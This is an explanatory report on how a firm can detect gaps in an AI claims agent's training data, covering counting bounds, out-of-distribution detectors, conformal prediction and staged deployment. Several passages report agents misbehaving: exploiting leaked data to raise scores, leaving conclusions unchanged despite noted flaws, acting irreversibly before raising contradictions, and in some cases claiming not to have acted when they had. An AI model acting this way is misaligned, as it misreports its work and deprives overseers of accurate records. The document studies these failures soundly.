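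Agents can also introduce leakage themselves. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on predicting at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. The available data included the length of the stay, which nobody knows at admission. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used information from after admission in all ten runs, but neither did so in any run when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. A simple program that kept adding whichever feature most improved the score made the same mistake, so the goal of improving the score is at least part of the cause. The results also depend on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak in its test even without the rule, while two models tested in August had often ignored the rule. If the firm records when each field is filled in, it could give its agent a similar instruction to use only what is known when a claim arrives.

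An agent may notice a flaw and still leave its conclusion unchanged. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 82.5 per cent of 800 attempts at research tasks. An AI judge classified the attempts, and the researchers are less confident in this category than in those where the evidence is a file or a line of code. But *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes the same behaviour. Its agents listed limitations in one section and left the findings and recommendations as they were. A manager who reads only the summary of such a report would miss the limitations.

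Other agents have acted on suspected errors in their data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two different agents that worked separately on Quran recitation data. Neither was asked to look for errors, but both flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled and refused to adjust their programs to fit it. A person then checked the example and corrected the label.

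## Whether a model's gaps can be detected before anyone acts on it

A model can answer confidently about something it has no data on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It has to divide its confidence between those two labels, so it may label an aeroplane a dog with near certainty. Engineers call such confident mistakes silent failures. A test set from the same source as the training data contains no aeroplanes, so it can't reveal the problem.

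A well-calibrated model can still have gaps that its confidence doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent assigns 99 per cent confidence to its answer on every claim and gets them all right except airline refunds, which are 1 per cent of claims. Its confidence matches its accuracy across all claims, but it is wrong on every refund with 99 per cent confidence. Small datasets also make calibration hard to measure. The usual check groups answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. If a model is right only 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 per cent, it still has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten such answers right, so a group of ten can fail to reveal the overconfidence.

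### What counting can show

Suppose the agent handles 100 test claims without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the firm can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, but not lower ones. For n tests without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/n, so 300 tests lower it to 1 per cent and 3,000 to 0.1 per cent. One failure in 100 tests raises it from 3 to 4.7 per cent.

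The limit holds only if the tests are independent. A hundred taxi receipts from one business trip give little more information than a few would. The limit also doesn't hold if the firm corrects the agent after each failure and then retests it on the same 100 claims.

The limit also applies only to the overall mix of claims. An agent that mishandles every airline refund has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. The archive holds about 80 refunds, and if the agent were tested on those separately and got them all right, its failure rate on refunds would probably be below 3.7 per cent. The same calculation isn't possible for Swiss claims because the archive has none.

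A different count, the number of kinds of case that appear only once, gives an estimate of how much a dataset is missing. Suppose accountants sort 200 random claims into kinds and find 30 kinds with only one claim each. The Good–Turing estimate is that 30/200, or 15 per cent, of future claims will be of kinds that don't appear among the 200. This is because any of the 200 claims could equally have arrived last, and 30 of them would then have been of a kind not found in the other 199.

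In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend this idea from missing kinds to kinds with too few examples. They measure the total probability of all kinds that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in the data. With a minimum of five examples, they report about 95 per cent both for movement recordings from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. That means only 14 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared at least five times.

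These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the data. The 1,674 wearable recordings cover 12 activities, an average of 140 each. The researchers get the figure of 95 per cent only after dividing each activity by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from the frequencies in the sample, without the Good–Turing correction, which gives zero probability to kinds that never appeared.

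Having few examples of a kind doesn't mean that a model will fail on it, since a rare diagnosis may resemble a common one. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × A₁ + B × A₂

where B is the share of cases with too few examples, A₁ is the accuracy on the other cases, and A₂ is the accuracy on the cases with too few examples. If B is 15 per cent, A₁ is 98 per cent and A₂ is 60 per cent, the agent gets 92.3 per cent of claims right. The firm can count its way to B but needs separate tests to find A₂.

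### Flagging unfamiliar cases

Counting can't show which of Monday's claims is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection gives each new case a score and flags those beyond a threshold. Common scores use:

- confidence, where a case looks suspicious if the model gives no answer a high probability;
- distance, where a case looks suspicious if the model's internal description of it, a list of numbers called features, is far from those of the training examples;
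- ensembles, where a case looks suspicious if several separately trained models disagree about it.

Li and colleagues argue that these scores don't measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that no known answer scores well above the others, which also happens with an ordinary receipt that is hard to classify. Distance helps only if the features capture what is unusual about a case, and training doesn't push a model to learn features that its task doesn't need. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, so it produced similar features for both. A standard distance score rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

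The firm's agent could have the same weakness. If all 50 claims are in euros, it may not learn to represent the currency, and a claim in francs then looks like any other.

When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar collection, distance scores improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one collection made detection worse for others. A developer can therefore tune a detector only for the kinds of unfamiliar cases they already know about.

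Ensembles depend on underspecification to reveal gaps, because models that agree on familiar cases may differ on unfamiliar ones. But this isn't guaranteed, and five agents trained on the same domestic claims could all file a Swiss receipt under the same wrong code. Li and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor larger models solve the underlying problem, though they accept that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

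A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on the same images by different methods, and tested 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to the level of the standard version, which got 76 per cent of familiar images right, and then got slightly worse. No detector was best for every model, and the pairing of model and detector explained much more of the variation in results than either did alone.

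Detectors also differ in what they detect. The percentages below show how often a score ranked a random pair of images correctly, as the AUC did for the sepsis model:

| Score | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Correctly classified against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 91% | 68% | 85% |
| Distance to similar examples (KNN) | 89% | 84% | 63% |
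| Statistics of internal activity (GRAM) | 90% | 90% | 50% |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the model classifies familiar ones correctly, but it is useless for finding mistakes on familiar images. The model's confidence score is much better for finding those mistakes. A firm wants to catch wrong answers whatever their cause, so it has reason to use both scores.

It is difficult to choose a detector without unfamiliar examples to test it on. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained a program to recommend a shortlist of detectors based on the geometry of a model's features. The performance gap between its shortlists and the best available detector in each case was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector overall. However,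 each shortlist was scored by its best member, and a user wouldn't know which one that was.

### Detection with small training sets

Bayesian neural networks are a promising option when data are scarce. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, while a Bayesian network has a range of plausible values. Drawing from these ranges many times produces something like an ensemble. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used 500 draws per prediction. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10) and tested each on four collections of other images. The table shows averages for one of their distance scores, with the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images:

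| Training data | Familiar images wrongly flagged, Bayesian | Familiar images wrongly flagged, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 30% | 52% |
| 1,000 digits | 20% | 45% |
| 5,000 digits | 11% | 23% |
| 5,000 photographs | 30% | 32% |

The Bayesian networks did much better than the ordinary ones on digits but only slightly better on photographs, where both kinds started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Detection was hardest when the unfamiliar photographs came from CIFAR-100, a related collection. In that test, the Bayesian network wrongly flagged 50 per cent of familiar images and the ordinary one 55 per cent. The Bayesian methods were also slower, taking 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.002 to 0.03.

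Even the better false-alarm rates would create a lot of work for a firm. Suppose it receives 2,000 claims a year, of which 20 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest would flag 19 unfamiliar claims and 396 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged claim in 22 would be unfamiliar. The firm would also have trouble setting the threshold, because Raina and Schmah needed the unfamiliar images to find the threshold that caught 95 per cent of them.

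### A guarantee and its limits

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The firm could apply it to budget codes as follows:

1. It sets aside 50 random claims with known codes that the agent hasn't trained on. These are the calibration claims.
2. For each one, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the correct code. A high score means that the agent was badly wrong.
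3. It sorts the scores and takes the 46th smallest as the threshold. The rank is 0.9 × (50 + 1), rounded up. Suppose this threshold is 0.85.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every code whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every code with a probability of at least 15 per cent.

If the agent gives "travel" 70 per cent, "training" 20 per cent and "meals" 10 per cent, the set contains travel and training, and an accountant chooses between them.

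The method works because the new claim comes from the same source as the 50 calibration claims, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. The probability that it falls within the first 46 is therefore 46/51, or 90.2 per cent. This is true even for a bad model, though its sets will tend to be larger.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases whose set contains the right answer. The guarantee of 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration samples the firm might have drawn, but the firm has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that coverage with N calibration cases and a threshold at rank m follows a beta distribution, Beta(m, N − m + 1). Its standard deviation is

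√(c(1 − c) / (N + 2)), with c = m/(N + 1)

With 50 claims, the standard deviation of true coverage is 4.1 percentage points, and there is about an 11 per cent chance that true coverage is below 85 per cent. With 1,000 claims, the standard deviation is 0.9 points. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that, with 100 cases, about 46 per cent of predictors had coverage below 90 per cent and about 10 per cent had coverage below 86 per cent.

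One proposal is to choose a higher rank, so that coverage reaches the target with 95 per cent confidence. With 50 claims, the firm would use the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th, which makes the sets larger and sends more claims to accountants. With fewer than 29 claims, even the largest score isn't enough to reach a 90 per cent target with that confidence.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a small test set adds further uncertainty. If the firm calibrates on 50 claims and tests on another 50, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

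Overall coverage can also hide a complete failure on one kind of case. If the sets contain the right code for 91 per cent of ordinary claims but for none of the refunds, overall coverage is still 90 per cent. The firm could calibrate separately on the 80 archived refunds. But it can't do this for every possible kind of claim, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions.

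Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any of the 51 places. If refunds rise to 30 per cent of claims and the sets miss all of them, coverage falls to about 64 per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that coverage under a shift need not follow the beta distribution either. If the firm knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to the types of calibration claim that have become more common. This doesn't help with Swiss claims, because the calibration data contains none. The agent may even appear certain about a Swiss claim by producing a set with a single wrong code.

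Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested conformal thresholds with few training examples in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. They wanted a robot to recognise when it couldn't read a gauge properly. Using a pretrained video encoder, they trained one world model on 14 videos of successful inspections and another on 14 videos of known failures. The system treats a video that fits neither model as an anomaly. With thresholds at the 90 per cent level and the researchers' preferred score, it correctly classified about 91 per cent of successes, known failures and anomalies.

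That score needed 82 more videos for calibration, and its accuracy depended strongly on the threshold. At the 95 per cent level it detected 77 per cent of anomalies, and at 100 per cent it detected none. Ho and colleagues compared these levels on the test videos, so the 91 per cent figure may be somewhat optimistic. The test also covered only anomalies they had thought of, such as glare and blur. They don't claim the conformal guarantee, because conditions at a site can change after calibration.

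### Agents that should stop or ask

A language-model agent could also detect a problem itself and either stop or ask for more information. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, contains about 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. According to *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in teams of agents, even strong reasoning models often answered them.

An agent's mistake can do more damage than a wrong answer because the agent acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair are identical except that one contains a change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or contradictory records. The agent has to complete the unchanged task and either refuse the changed one or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

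The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models correctly went ahead 80.6 per cent of the time but correctly held back only 59.1 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini on pairs, but was better at holding back and worse at completing tasks. Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at dealing with conflicting evidence. They were no more cautious when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

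When the problem came to light only during the work, in 74 per cent of failures the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6 per cent of the tasks where they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user that they hadn't or that they were refusing to. A firm therefore has to check the record of actions as well as the agent's final message.

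These results are from July 2026 and don't include the newest models, which may do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it even as they got better at completing tasks. A model's success on one task in a pair hardly predicted whether it would abstain on the other.

Recognising a gap in training data is harder than what the tests measure. In *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop is visible in the instructions, the tools or the results. But a Swiss receipt can be complete and consistent, and nothing in it would show the agent that its 50 examples were all domestic. The firm can make the gap visible by listing the kinds of claim the agent has learned from in its instructions, and telling it to refer anything else to a person. Because agents often ignored visible warnings, an ordinary program should enforce the list where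 it can.

### Safeguards before and during use

Safety engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates its limits with a car that recognises traffic signs. If the car is built for Europe, Chinese signs are outside its domain. Restricting the car to Europe avoids those signs, but it may still meet a rare European sign that hardly appears in the training data, or one that the data include but the model failed to learn.

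The firm could let its agent handle only domestic claims in euros, of kinds that appear at least five times in the data. A list of permitted claims is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also excludes claims that nobody thought of. The case for this safeguard is mainly logical, since the agent can't mishandle a claim it never receives. People would still have to handle the excluded claims. The list also wouldn't stop the agent from relying on shortcuts such as red circles, because new domestic claims without circles would still qualify.

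The firm could reveal such a shortcut by testing the agent on outside data, such as new, unmarked receipts from unregistered suppliers. Evidence for this safeguard is strong. One COVID-19 system missed many more cases in a multinational collection than in images from a single hospital. Hodge and colleagues recommend independent testers and test data that developers can't use for training. Such data is hard to get. Before opening in Zurich, the firm would need Swiss claims from another company and someone who knows how to process them.

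In a staged deployment, the agent first proposes decisions on live claims but can't act on them. An accountant decides each claim without seeing the agent's proposal. After 300 random claims without a disagreement, the firm can rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, provided the accountant is right. The agent can then start handling small payments on its own. The trial can expose problems that nobody predicted, but it will miss seasonal ones if it lasts only a few months. Large failures show up quickly. The Epic Sepsis Model did so badly in its independent test that a trial with 30 sepsis patients would probably have revealed a problem.

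Human review can continue after the trial, though direct evidence that it helps is limited. In the small experiment with AI research agents, removing human approval led to only three more failures in 20 runs. Reviewing only the claims that a detector flags would miss silent failures, so accountants should also check a random sample of the others. If they check 100 claims a year and the agent fails on 1 per cent, they have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

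The costs differ considerably. Suppose again that the firm receives 2,000 claims a year, 15 per cent of them of unfamiliar kinds, and that an accountant needs six minutes to process or check one:

| Safeguard | Accountants' time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude unfamiliar kinds of claim | 30 hours a year | Shortcuts and other errors on permitted claims |
| Test on 100 outside claims | 10 hours, plus the cost of obtaining them | Situations missing from the outside data |
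| Trial on 300 live claims | 30 hours | Rare, seasonal and later problems |
| Check a random 5 per cent | 10 hours a year | Most individual errors |
| Check every claim | 200 hours a year | Errors that accountants also make or overlook |

Checking every claim takes as long as processing them all by hand, so it makes sense only where mistakes are very serious or checking is much quicker than doing the work. The first four safeguards together take 80 hours in the first year and 40 in later years.

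Hodge and colleagues add that developers need a plan for responding to monitoring alerts that covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to correct the problem. The firm also needs to plan for changes in the work itself. If it opens an office in Zurich, its 300 successful domestic claims don't set an upper limit on the failure rate for Swiss claims, so the Swiss claims need their own trial.
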